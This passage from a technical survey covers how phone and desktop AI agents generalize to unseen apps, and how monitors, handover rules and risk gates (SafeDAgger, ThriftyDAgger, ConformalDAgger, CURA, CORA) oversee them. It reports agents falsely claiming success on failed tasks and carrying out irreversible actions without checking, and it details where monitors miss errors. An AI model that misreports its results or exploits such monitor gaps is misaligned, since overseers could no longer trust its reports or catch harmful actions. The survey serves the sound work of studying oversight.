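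Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization in Online Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Agents*, built a benchmark for this, AndroidWorld-Generalization. It splits AndroidWorld's tasks at three levels. An unseen instance is a familiar type of task with new details, such as a dinner instead of a lunch. An unseen template is a new type of task in a familiar app, such as deleting a taxi fare. The third level is an unseen app. The researchers balanced the difficulty of training and test tasks and gave the agent, a seven-billion-parameter model already cloned from GUI recordings, 500 training steps at each level:

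| New in the test | Training tasks | Test tasks | Gain in success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instance | 1,149 in 17 apps | 234 in the same apps | 21.8 points |
| Template | 836 in 14 apps | 54 in the same apps | 15.7 points |
| App | 905 in 12 apps | 48 in five other apps | 8.3 points |

The 8.3-point gain on new apps is a bit over a third of the 21.8-point gain on unseen instances. The often-quoted gain on unseen instances is 26.1 points, from 23.0% to 49.1%, but it is a less fair comparison because it comes from a longer run that began with easy tasks and from a test on all 116 AndroidWorld templates.

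In the two harder tests, success levelled off early while success on the training tasks kept rising. What the agent learned was increasingly specific to those training tasks. A second reinforcement learning algorithm gave the same 8.3-point gain in new apps. That is only four of the 48 test tasks, and half of those tasks come from a single recipe app, so the figure could easily differ with five other apps.

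Gu and colleagues also looked for skills that carried over between templates. In one case, the agent learned to delete a named recipe from a list after training on tasks that involved searching for a food by name. Finding the right item in a list is a general skill that a developer would hope to teach only once. But the agent had practised in that same app, and the example doesn't involve recovering from a mistake.

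### A little practice in the right app

The researchers then let the trained agent practise in the five new apps for 50 more training steps. It had eight tasks per app, of the same types as the test tasks but with different details. When each app had its own copy of the model, success rose by 10.4 points, from 27.1% to 37.5%. That was 6.3 points better than when one model learned all five apps together. Fifty steps in the target app raised success slightly more than the earlier 500 steps in twelve other apps. This favours practice in the apps where the agent will work, although the two gains aren't strictly comparable because the earlier training may have made the later practice more effective.

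Separate copies also avoid the problem that learning a new app can make an agent worse at the ones it already knew. *Selective Knowledge Control for Continual Learning of GUI Agents over Application Streams* (2026) describes a way to limit this within one model by protecting neurons that hold knowledge of earlier apps. Training leaves protected neurons unchanged when the new app doesn't activate them, and otherwise changes them only in directions that don't overlap with earlier updates.

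### CoAdapt-GUI: what may cross from one app to another

*CoAdapt-GUI* adds a written memory to this kind of practice. The agent updates both the memory and a small set of extra weights using its own attempts in the new app, without demonstrations. The large underlying model stays fixed.

The memory starts with what can be carried over from other apps. A language model writes two records from runs in the training apps. One is a map of an app's screens, with their labels, buttons and transitions, and is used only in that app. The other is a list of general workflows, which covers when each one applies, what to do, what tends to go wrong and how to check that the task is complete. For the lunch expense, "the plus button in the corner opens a new expense" would stay with app A, while "Open the form for a new entry, fill in every field, save, then reopen the entry to check it" could move to app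 B.

This is a sensible way to handle the problem of the plus button that opens a new account in app B, since the memory never mentions the button. The filter can still miss some app-specific details. A program rejects entries that contain the source app's name or internal identifiers, but the rule against button labels, screen coordinates and task details relies mainly on instructions to the model that writes the entries. An app also receives workflows only from apps in the same Google Play category, so a map app gets none if the agent has trained on no other map apps.

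Practice in the new app then goes in rounds:

1. The system picks a practice task and up to two versions of the memory.
2. The agent attempts the task four times with each version, starting from the same restored state, and a program checks each result.
3. Versions that lead to more successes get higher ratings.
4. Claude Opus 4.7, a stronger model, compares successful and failed attempts and proposes a revised memory.
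5. When there are enough useful comparisons, training adjusts the small set of weights, comparing attempts only if they had the same task and the same memory.

The system rates a revised memory only on later rounds, not on the attempts that led to the revision. After practice, the system freezes the best-rated memory and the weights for the test.

On the unseen-app tasks of AndroidWorld-Generalization, the full method reached 45.0%, and adapting only the memory reached 35.0%. Gu and colleagues had reported 37.5% for adapting only the weights. The practice tasks were again of the same types as the test tasks.

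A second test, AndroidWorld Plus, keeps whole task types out of practice. In the expense app Pro Expense, for example, the agent practises mostly on adding expenses and then has to delete particular ones. The test has 105 episodes in 12 apps that the source training left out. The table separates apps whose category also appeared in the source training from those whose category was new:

| Method | Familiar category | New category | All |
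|---|---|---|---|
| Agent trained on other apps | 47.2% | 29.4% | 38.6% |
| With workflows from other apps, no practice | 56.5% | 29.4% | 43.3% |
| Practice changes weights only | 53.7% | 25.5% | 40.0% |
| Practice changes memory only | 63.9% | 31.4% | 48.1% |
| Practice changes both | 70.4% | 34.3% | 52.9% |

Half of the memory's 9.5-point gain came before the agent had used the new app, so written knowledge from one expense tracker seems to help with another. This is some of the better evidence for carry-over, but the workflows mix ordinary procedures with advice on mistakes, and the test can't separate their effects.

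The evidence is much weaker in new categories. The agent solved 16 of 51 episodes with memory alone and 13 with weights alone, compared with 15 without practice. Some of the held-out task types also closely resemble the practised ones. In the settings app, for example, the agent practises turning Bluetooth on and off and is then tested on Wi-Fi.

In one record from Chrome, the agent failed every attempt for 11 rounds, then succeeded in one of four attempts in round 12. In that attempt it used a revised memory with instructions to deal with first-launch screens, check that each action had changed the screen, and try something else after repeated actions had no effect. None of this advice is specific to Chrome, so a general habit learned in one app may help in another. However, a single success is weak evidence for this, and the system here found the advice by failing in the target app.

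### MobileForge: hints instead of a teacher's actions

*MobileForge* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to correction. The system explores an app, generates practice tasks from what it finds, and has the agent attempt each one several times. After each attempt, a critic model labels it a success or failure, marks every step as reasonable or not, and writes a hint for the next attempt. In an audio recorder app, the agent typed a new filename after the old one without clearing the field. The hint was to clear the field first, and the second attempt succeeded.

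Training then drops the tasks the agent always finished and uses the reasonable steps from its best attempt at each of the others, including those it never finished. The labels are the agent's own actions, so this isn't DAgger. The critic's hints partly replace the teacher by steering the agent towards better actions. With the hints, the agent solved 77% of 200 generated tasks within four attempts, up from 52% without them.

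Liu and colleagues practised only in AndroidWorld's apps and then also tested on MobileWorld, a separate and harder phone benchmark that supplied no practice tasks or feedback. The table shows how many tasks two agents completed on the first attempt:

| Agent | Practice | AndroidWorld (116 tasks) | MobileWorld (117 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | None | 47 | 9 |
| | 200 tasks, no hints | 49 | 12 |
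| | 200 tasks, with hints | 55 | 15 |
| | 900 tasks, with hints | 59 | 12 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | None | 65 | 44 |
| | 200 tasks, no hints | 71 | 43 |
| | 200 tasks, with hints | 75 | 46 |
| | 900 tasks, with hints | 78 | 48 |

With 900 practice tasks, one agent's success rate on AndroidWorld rose from 40.5% to 50.9% and the other's from 56.0% to 67.2%. On MobileWorld, their rates rose from 7.7% to 10.3% and from 37.6% to 41.0%. Each agent completed 12 or 13 more tasks on AndroidWorld, where it had practiced, and three or four more on MobileWorld, where it had not.

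Comparing the rows with and without hints is the closest to a controlled test of whether correction carries over, because both versions practised on the same 200 tasks. With hints, each agent completed three more MobileWorld tasks. This is consistent with the agents learning general habits, but a difference of three tasks out of 117 could be luck. When Qwen3-VL-8B practised on 900 tasks instead of 200, it completed four more tasks on AndroidWorld but three fewer on MobileWorld, which looks more like specialisation than a strengthening of general habits.

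### UI-Mem: a memory with no practice in the new app

In Xiao, Wang and colleagues' *UI-Mem* (2026), the agent builds a memory while training in some apps, then uses it in others without further practice. The memory stores workflows, shorter skills such as filling in a field, and failure patterns such as tapping "save" before entering a filename. The system replaces names, dates and other details with blanks, which it fills in for each new task.

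During training, the agent gets the full memory on some attempts at a task, only the workflow on others, and nothing on the rest. Because training compares these attempts within one group, it pushes the unaided agent to behave more like the aided one. The aim is to build the habits into the weights so that the agent can work without the memory.

Xiao and colleagues tested the agent on AndroidLab, a benchmark of 138 tasks in nine apps. Five of the apps were absent from its training: Bluecoins, Cantook, Maps.me, Pi Music and Zoom. In each of these five, the trained agent matched or beat the original model without using its memory. Adding the memory improved results further, most of all in Bluecoins and Maps.me. Across all nine apps, training raised an eight-billion-parameter model's score from 34.8% to 43.5%, and adding the memory raised it to 44.9%. A four-billion-parameter model gained far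 less, going from 37.0% to 37.7% with training and to 39.9% with the memory as well.

Training therefore helped even in apps the model had not practiced in, at least for the larger model. That model gained 19.2 points on AndroidWorld, about twice its gain on AndroidLab.

If no stored task matches a new instruction, UI-Mem retrieves the closest analogy, while CoAdapt-GUI would retrieve nothing for an unfamiliar category. An analogy gives the agent somewhere to start in app B, but it may also bring back the wrong idea about the plus button, and the agent relies on it without first testing it in app B.

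### What practice requires, and what a phone offers

The methods that gained most in new apps also asked most of those apps:

| Method | Attempts in the new app | Return to an earlier state | Who or what judges the result | Source of advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger | Repeated runs | Fresh start for each run | No judge needed | Teacher who knows the right action on every screen |
| Weight adaptation (Gu and colleagues) | 50 training steps on eight tasks | Emulator | Coded check | None |
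| CoAdapt-GUI | Up to 160 per app | Emulator | Coded check | Stronger model that reads the attempts |
| MobileForge | Several for each generated task | Emulator | Critic model | Hints from the critic |
| UI-Mem | None | Not needed | Not needed | Memory from other apps |

An agent can practice on tasks the user needs done on their phone, but the phone usually can't undo an attempt, so 160 attempts at recording a lunch could leave many false lunch entries in the user's accounts. CoAdapt-GUI's practice took place only in emulators that could be reset, because exploring a new app may expose private information or trigger irreversible actions. Xiao and colleagues warn that an exploring agent might delete data or make a financial transaction.

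An emulator with a test account works best for an app that keeps its data on the device. For a company's expense system, someone would have to set up a copy that isn't connected to the real accounts.

An unfamiliar app also lacks a coded success check, but a model can partly replace it. Xiao and colleagues had a vision model describe each screen and action in words, then had a language model check the descriptions against the task. This judge was right 90.0% of the time, compared with 72.4% when the same vision model judged the screenshots directly. But if the agent succeeds in 27% of its attempts and the judge is wrong about 10% of both successes and failures, nearly a quarter of the attempts it accepts will be failures, and training would reinforce them. The user could judge instead, but most users don't have the patience for 160 attempts.

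A phone's owner can supply the knowledge that DAgger's theory assumes, without a coded check. An owner who already uses app B can record one demonstration for a retrieval agent such as LearnAct, or take over when the agent goes wrong. This doesn't help much if the owner is also new to app B.

### Can a stronger model teach an app it hasn't seen?

A stronger model, the obvious substitute, may not know the right action on app B's screens either. In an example Tran and colleagues give from AnyAppBench, GPT-5.1 created a contact in Google Contacts, saved it and marked it as a favourite, but failed at the same kind of task in another app, Right Contact. Cloning its actions there would have taught a student to fail the same way.

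Advice written without looking at the app has a similar weakness. In the five categories where Gemini-3.1-Pro's generic plans lowered success, Qwen3-VL-8B's success rate fell by 10.7 points, the only statistically clear change among the five agents tested. The average loss was larger in the original apps than in the new ones, so unfamiliar layouts can't fully explain it. Gemini's plans did not help in these categories even though it is a stronger model.

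General advice also isn't always enough. In one failed desktop run that Bu and colleagues describe, an agent was looking for the command "Install from VSIX", which adds an extension to a code editor. It looked in the wrong menu, gave up and opened the extension file through the "File" menu instead. A habit of checking results could have helped it notice that the extension wasn't installed, but not find the command.

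A stronger model is more reliable when it comments on actions the agent has already taken. Once the agent has tapped an icon and a calendar has opened, the screenshots show what the icon does, whether or not the model knew before. Claude Opus 4.7 reviews attempts this way in CoAdapt-GUI, and it also has the result of each coded check. The small gain in new app categories suggests that reading the attempts doesn't replace knowledge of the app, at least within 20 rounds.

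The critic may not need to be stronger than the student. Liu and colleagues used Qwen3-VL-8B as both student and critic. As a critic, it judged 77.0% of attempts correctly, against 89.75% for a critic that left the final decision to Gemini-3.1-Pro. The student still improved from 47 completed AndroidWorld tasks to 52, the same number as with the Gemini critic. On MobileWorld it completed 11 tasks, two more than before training and two fewer than with the Gemini critic. A model can be useful for judging attempts even if it can't reliably find the right action itself.

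So a stronger model can act as the teacher for app B if it studies the app first. In *Improving Proficiency and Efficiency of Android GUI Agents via Self-Generating Tool Actions* (2026), a model explores an app and writes a guide for the agent, with procedures, success checks and ways to recover from failure. Its instructions forbid inventing labels, routes or recovery paths, and require the guide to list what the model left unexplored. Official tutorials can supply more procedures, as they do for scientific software in TutorialGUI, provided that the procedures are tested.

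The guide also lists risky controls, which the model should recognise before it taps them. The model can safely learn to close a calendar by trying. But if app B has an unlabelled button that might send money, the model needs documentation, a test account or a person who knows what the button does.

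## Can the error be bounded once the agent is deployed?

A user's own phone usually offers no way to restore the starting state or check whether a task succeeded, and the only teacher is a person who will answer a few questions per task. The agent therefore needs a rule for when to ask. Some such rules have guarantees, but these rarely cover task success.

The agent's own report can't replace the missing success check. In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) ran a desktop agent on 361 OSWorld tasks. It completed 290 and falsely claimed success in 64 of its 71 failures. It had a command for reporting failure but never used it. False claims of success were less common in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), where screen-only agents made them in 42% of their classified failures.

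### What a monitor could achieve

Suppose a monitor examines each action before it takes effect. It catches 65% of the wrong ones, and a person does those steps instead. The error rate falls from $e$ to $0.35e$, so a 15-step task succeeds with probability $(1-0.35e)^{15}$ if the agent never recovers from the errors that get through. If the monitor also stops 10% of the correct actions, the expected number of interruptions is

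$$15\,\bigl[0.65e + 0.10(1-e)\bigr]$$

| Error rate | Success without monitor | Success with monitor | Mistakes caught per task | False alarms per task | Interruptions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $e=0.05$ | 46% | 77% | 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| $e=0.15$ | 9% | 45% | 1.5 | 1.3 | 2.7 |

The 65% figure is optimistic. It matches the best error-awareness rate Bu and colleagues measured, but they measured it in agents that had already made the mistake. Their annotators also studied 300 failed runs and found that some mistakes can only be identified several steps later.

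The calculation assumes that errors are independent, that the monitor is equally likely to catch each one, and that the person always acts correctly. A monitor that catches 65% of errors on average could catch 95% in familiar apps and 35% in new ones. If $e=0.15$ in both, success would be 89% in familiar apps and 21% in new ones.

### SafeDAgger: predicting disagreement with the teacher

Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, add a second network to the one that steers a simulated car. The second network predicts from the camera image whether the first network's steering will differ from the teacher's by more than a threshold $\tau$. If so, the teacher takes over. Only these states get new labels, which saves the teacher work.

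Zhang and Cho say the car avoids dangerous situations "assuming the availability of a good safety policy", which means the second network, but their argument doesn't limit how often that network is wrong. They also say that their method, SafeDAgger, inherits much of DAgger's guarantee if $\tau$ gradually rises. But once $\tau$ is larger than every difference between the learner's and teacher's actions, the teacher never takes over and the method is ordinary DAgger. The inherited guarantee therefore covers the learner acting alone where it trained, but not the handover rule.

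They expect the second network to cope better with unfamiliar states, since telling a crowded road from an empty one is simpler than steering. Similarly, a network might find it easier to learn to recognise a payment page than to complete it. It would still need labelled screens, and there are none from app B.

### ThriftyDAgger: a budget for questions

In human-gated DAgger, a person has to watch the whole run. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) instead lets a robot ask for help when its estimate of either novelty or risk is too high. Novelty is measured by how much several separately trained copies of the policy disagree about the next action. Risk is one minus the estimated chance of reaching the goal.

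The user sets a budget, such as requests at 1% of steps. The program then sets the novelty and risk thresholds so that 1% of the states visited so far exceed each one. No theorem guarantees that requests stay within the budget. Exceeding either threshold can trigger a request, so the total can approach twice the budget. In a test with a 1% budget, novelty triggered requests at 1.15% of steps and risk at another 0.79%. The thresholds also depend on future states resembling past ones. In app B, every screen might count as novel, and the agent would ask at all 15 steps. Estimating risk also requires a signal that shows when the robot has reached the goal.

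The robot in this test had to thread a ring over a peg. After training, it succeeded alone in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 24 for behavior cloning with a similar amount of data and 57 for human-gated DAgger. With a person available, it succeeded in all 20 attempts. It asked for help an average of 1.35 times per attempt, but the person performed about 20% of the actions because each takeover lasted a while.

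Hoque and colleagues measure the burden on the person as the number of interruptions times the sum of the time lost switching attention and the actions taken per interruption. If switching to the phone and back takes as long as ten taps, the 1.9 interruptions in the lunch expense example would take as long as 21 taps, including the person's actions, while recording the lunch by hand takes 15. Handover saves time only if the person can switch quickly or the task is long.

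A strict budget also leaves some errors uncorrected. With a perfect monitor and one question per task, the agent succeeds only if it would have made at most one mistake. The chance of that is 83% at $e=0.05$ and 32% at $e=0.15$.

### ConformalDAgger: intervals that adjust to feedback

Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, put an interval around the action that the robot predicts. The robot asks for help when the interval becomes too wide. Its half-width $q_t$ changes whenever the teacher gives the right action:

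$$q_{t+1} = q_t + \frac{\gamma}{p_t}\,(\text{err}_t - \alpha)\,\text{obs}_t$$

Here $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the teacher's action lies outside the interval and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$ is the target miss rate, for example 10%. The term $\text{obs}_t$ is 1 if the teacher answers, which happens with probability $p_t$, and $\gamma$ is the step size. A miss widens the interval and a hit narrows it slightly. With constant $\gamma$ and $p$, and a prediction error that never exceeds $B$, their Proposition 1 becomes

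$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t - \alpha\right| \;\leq\; \frac{1}{T}\left(\frac{B}{\gamma} + \frac{1}{p}\right)$$

This guarantee is unusually broad because it holds for any sequence of situations, including a changing one. However, the program must know $p$, and the guarantee holds only on average over which steps happen to get answers, because an interval that never receives an answer never changes. The chance of an answer also can't depend on whether the action was wrong. In the experiments, the teacher answered the robot's questions and also stepped in at a random 20% of steps. Real users are more likely to step in when they notice a mistake, which would violate this last condition.

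If $\gamma$ is a tenth of $B$ and the teacher answers one step in ten, the right side of the bound is $20/T$. This exceeds 1 for a single 15-step task, so the bound is uninformative. The bound guarantees a miss rate within five points of its target only after 400 steps, or about 27 tasks of that length. ConformalDAgger resets its interval at the start of every episode, so in its current form it wouldn't accumulate those steps across tasks. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that real deployments are finite.

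A miss doesn't necessarily mean a failed task, and the bound doesn't limit how many questions the robot asks. When the simulated teacher switched to a new goal, interventions under ConformalDAgger rose from about 20% of steps to about 60%, and the robot learned the new goal faster than with most earlier methods. Starting the robot from a new position is closer to showing an agent an unseen screen, and in that test ConformalDAgger did about as well as the earlier methods.

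### Handover in real software

*OS-Kairos* (Cheng, Wu et al., 2025) trains a phone agent to score its confidence in each action from 1 to 5 and to ask for help when the score is too low. GPT-4o provided the training scores by judging an earlier agent's actions in 12 apps. The paper reports a precision of over 70% for the requests for help on recorded tasks.

The agents were also tested on 50 tasks on real phones, where the original agent completed 26%. OS-Kairos completed 32% when GPT-4o answered its requests for help and 70% when a person did. GPT-4o working alone completed 36%. The quality of the answers therefore mattered a great deal, although a current model would give better answers than GPT-4o.

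People can also decide when to take over from the agent. In *ProSoftArena* (2026), this raised Qwen2.5-VL's success on one level of VS Code tasks from 6.7% to 66.7%. Letting the agents ask for help instead gained little because they rarely asked.

Other systems call a stronger model instead of a person. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) uses small monitors to decide when to make the call, and this worked better than checking at fixed intervals. In an example from *LEASH* (2026), a weak agent spent 23 steps searching for a LibreOffice extension without installing it. A stronger agent then took over and installed it from the command line.

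Kumar and colleagues add a statistical guarantee to this kind of alarm. Their method, CURA, keeps a running total of signs of trouble, such as unusually long outputs and phrases like "not working", and raises the alarm when the total passes a threshold. They use successful runs to set the threshold so that, with 95% confidence, at most a share $\alpha$ of successful runs will trigger the alarm. At $\alpha=10\%$, the alarm caught 42% of failures, typically 31 steps before the end of the run.

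At $\alpha=20\%$, Claude Opus 5 stepped in after each alarm, which happened on 84 of the 361 tasks. When these tasks were rerun with its help, 23 that had failed succeeded and eight that had succeeded failed, so the number of successful tasks rose from 290 to 305. Chance differences between runs may explain some of these changes.

CURA's guarantee covers only false alarms, and only in conditions like those used to set the threshold. When the agent was given a stronger planner, the false-alarm rate tripled. At $\alpha=10\%$, the alarm also missed every failure in the media-player and document tasks, where failed runs tended to end quickly without obvious trouble. A 15-step lunch-expense task could also end before enough evidence builds up.

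### Confident in the wrong button

A confidence score is itself a prediction, learned mostly on familiar screens, so the agent may be almost certain about tapping the misleading plus button in app B. Kumar and colleagues describe a similar failure in a document task. The agent carried out its plan correctly, but the plan contained wrong assumptions about the required style and would have scored 0.29. With the right content, the same agent scored 0.99, although its behaviour looked the same in both runs.

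How well a confidence measure works also depends on the model. *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (Kumar, Tayebati et al., 2026) compares 27 scores for predicting whether a single click is wrong. It reports each score's AUROC, the chance that a wrong click gets a higher error score than a correct one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On the same desktop screenshots, asking the model how confident it was gave an AUROC of 0.88 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.48 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The ranking of the scores on open models was fairly stable across datasets, but it was almost useless for predicting which scores would work on commercial models.

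### Distance to a stored screen as the alarm

Some of the best alarm scores in that benchmark measure the distance between the model's internal representations of a new case and of earlier examples. For one specialised GUI model, one such score reached an AUROC of 0.82 on desktop screenshots, the highest of any method there. If the scores for correct and wrong clicks follow bell curves of equal width, this alarm catches about half the errors at a 10% false-alarm rate. In the worked example, success at $e=0.15$ would then be 31%, instead of the 45% achieved when the alarm catches 65% of errors. Catching 65% requires an AUROC of about 0.88, close to the best results for open models in the whole benchmark.

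Even these figures may be too high for app B. Kumar and colleagues fitted the distance measure on labelled examples from the dataset they tested, and a user who opens app B for the first time has none.

A simpler alarm would measure the distance from the current screenshot to the nearest stored one, as the nearest-neighbour bounds do. It can sound too rarely or too often. Turning on the "reimbursable" switch barely changes the screenshot, so the alarm would not sound when the agent is about to tap the switch while it is already on. In app B, every screen may be far from the three recordings of app A, so the alarm could sound at all 15 steps.

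Results from ThriftyDAgger support combining distance with another measure. When a person was available, the robot succeeded in 18 of 20 attempts with the novelty alarm alone, 12 with the risk alarm alone, and all 20 with both.

A distance alarm could still be useful on the first screen of app B to detect that the app is new. The agent could then ask for one demonstration instead of 15 separate answers. Both take the user about 15 actions, but a retrieval agent can reuse the demonstration.

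### Checking before an irreversible action

A monitor can catch the stray calendar one step late, but it has to catch a payment to the wrong person before the tap. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) calls it "irreversibility blindness" when an agent fails to distinguish reversible actions from irreversible ones and treats "Confirm Delete" the same way as "Next".

Telling the user afterwards doesn't help much either. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested agents on cancellation requests that could refer to more than one record. In one version of the test, Qwen3.5-27B mentioned the other match in its final message in 63% of the runs where it went ahead, but the cancellation had already gone through by then.

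*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) checks each phone action before it happens. One model scores the risk of the proposed action, so it can treat "Cancel" and "Confirm Transfer" differently on the same screen. The program carries out the action if the score is below a threshold. Otherwise, a second model decides whether to reconsider, stop or ask the user.

To set the threshold, the researchers use $n$ actions labelled as harmful or harmless. They choose the highest threshold for which

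$$\frac{(\text{harmful actions let through}) + 1}{n+1} \;\leq\; \alpha$$

The expected share of proposed actions that are both harmful and carried out is then at most $\alpha$, provided that new actions are exchangeable with the labelled ones. Roughly, this means that new and labelled actions come from the same mixture of apps, tasks and agent behaviour.

The limit applies to each action, so the permitted risk adds up over a task. At $\alpha=1\%$, a 15-step task could contain 0.15 harmful actions on average. In a test on 1,075 actions with a limit of 5%, CORA flagged 10% of the actions, and 2.42% of all actions were harmful and got through. If every step carried that risk independently, 31% of 15-step tasks would include at least one harmful action. Everyday tasks presumably offer fewer chances to do harm, and CORA intervened on only 0.42% of steps in a set of harmless tasks.

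An average also gives a wrong payment the same weight as any other harmful action, so payments need a stricter rule that requires the user to confirm each one. Suppose the agent makes 100 payments and would choose the wrong recipient in five of them. A monitor that catches 65% of errors lets 1.75 through on average. If the user has to confirm every payment, only the mistakes the user overlooks get through, but every payment interrupts the user. CORA asked for confirmation when its agent reached a one-tap purchase in an app store. The rule fails if the agent doesn't recognise the payment button, as could happen in app B.

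### What can be promised in app B

The methods bound different quantities:

| Method | What it bounds | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | Nothing about the handover itself | The safety classifier is good |
| ThriftyDAgger | Share of steps with a request, approximately | New states resemble those already visited |
| ConformalDAgger | Average miss rate over a long run | Answers arrive with a known probability, whether or not the action was wrong |
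| CURA | False alarms on successful runs | Same agent and kind of task as in calibration |
| CORA | Average rate of harmful actions carried out | New actions are exchangeable with the labelled ones |

A developer can set a strict limit on the number of questions the agent asks in any app by making it stop when it reaches the limit. Stopping also limits the damage, but it leaves some tasks unfinished. ConformalDAgger can also bound the average miss rate, but it needs a long series of answers, and in app B those answers are themselves data from the new app.

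The chance of failure in app B can't be bounded without data from that app. Two versions of app B could have identical screens, with a plus button that opens a new expense in one and a new account in the other. An agent that has seen neither can't tell which version it is using, so it must either ask or risk being wrong. The same could be true of any other button.

CORA's formula leads to the same conclusion. With no labelled actions from app B, $n=0$ and the left side is 1, so no threshold satisfies a limit below 100% and the agent has to ask about every action. Feng and colleagues suggest handling a change of apps by giving more weight to labelled actions from the apps the user opens most, but app B has no labelled actions to reweight.

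*How Many Pixels Is a Digit Worth?* (2026), which proposes another confidence score for clicks, recommends monitoring each app separately and recalibrating when conditions change. The amount of data required depends on how low the error limit must be and whether it applies to single actions or whole tasks. Three checked runs of the lunch expense in app B would supply 45 labelled actions. Even if none were harmful, the lowest limit CORA's formula could support is $1/46$, or 2.2% per action. For whole tasks, 20 independent successes in a row would show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 14%.
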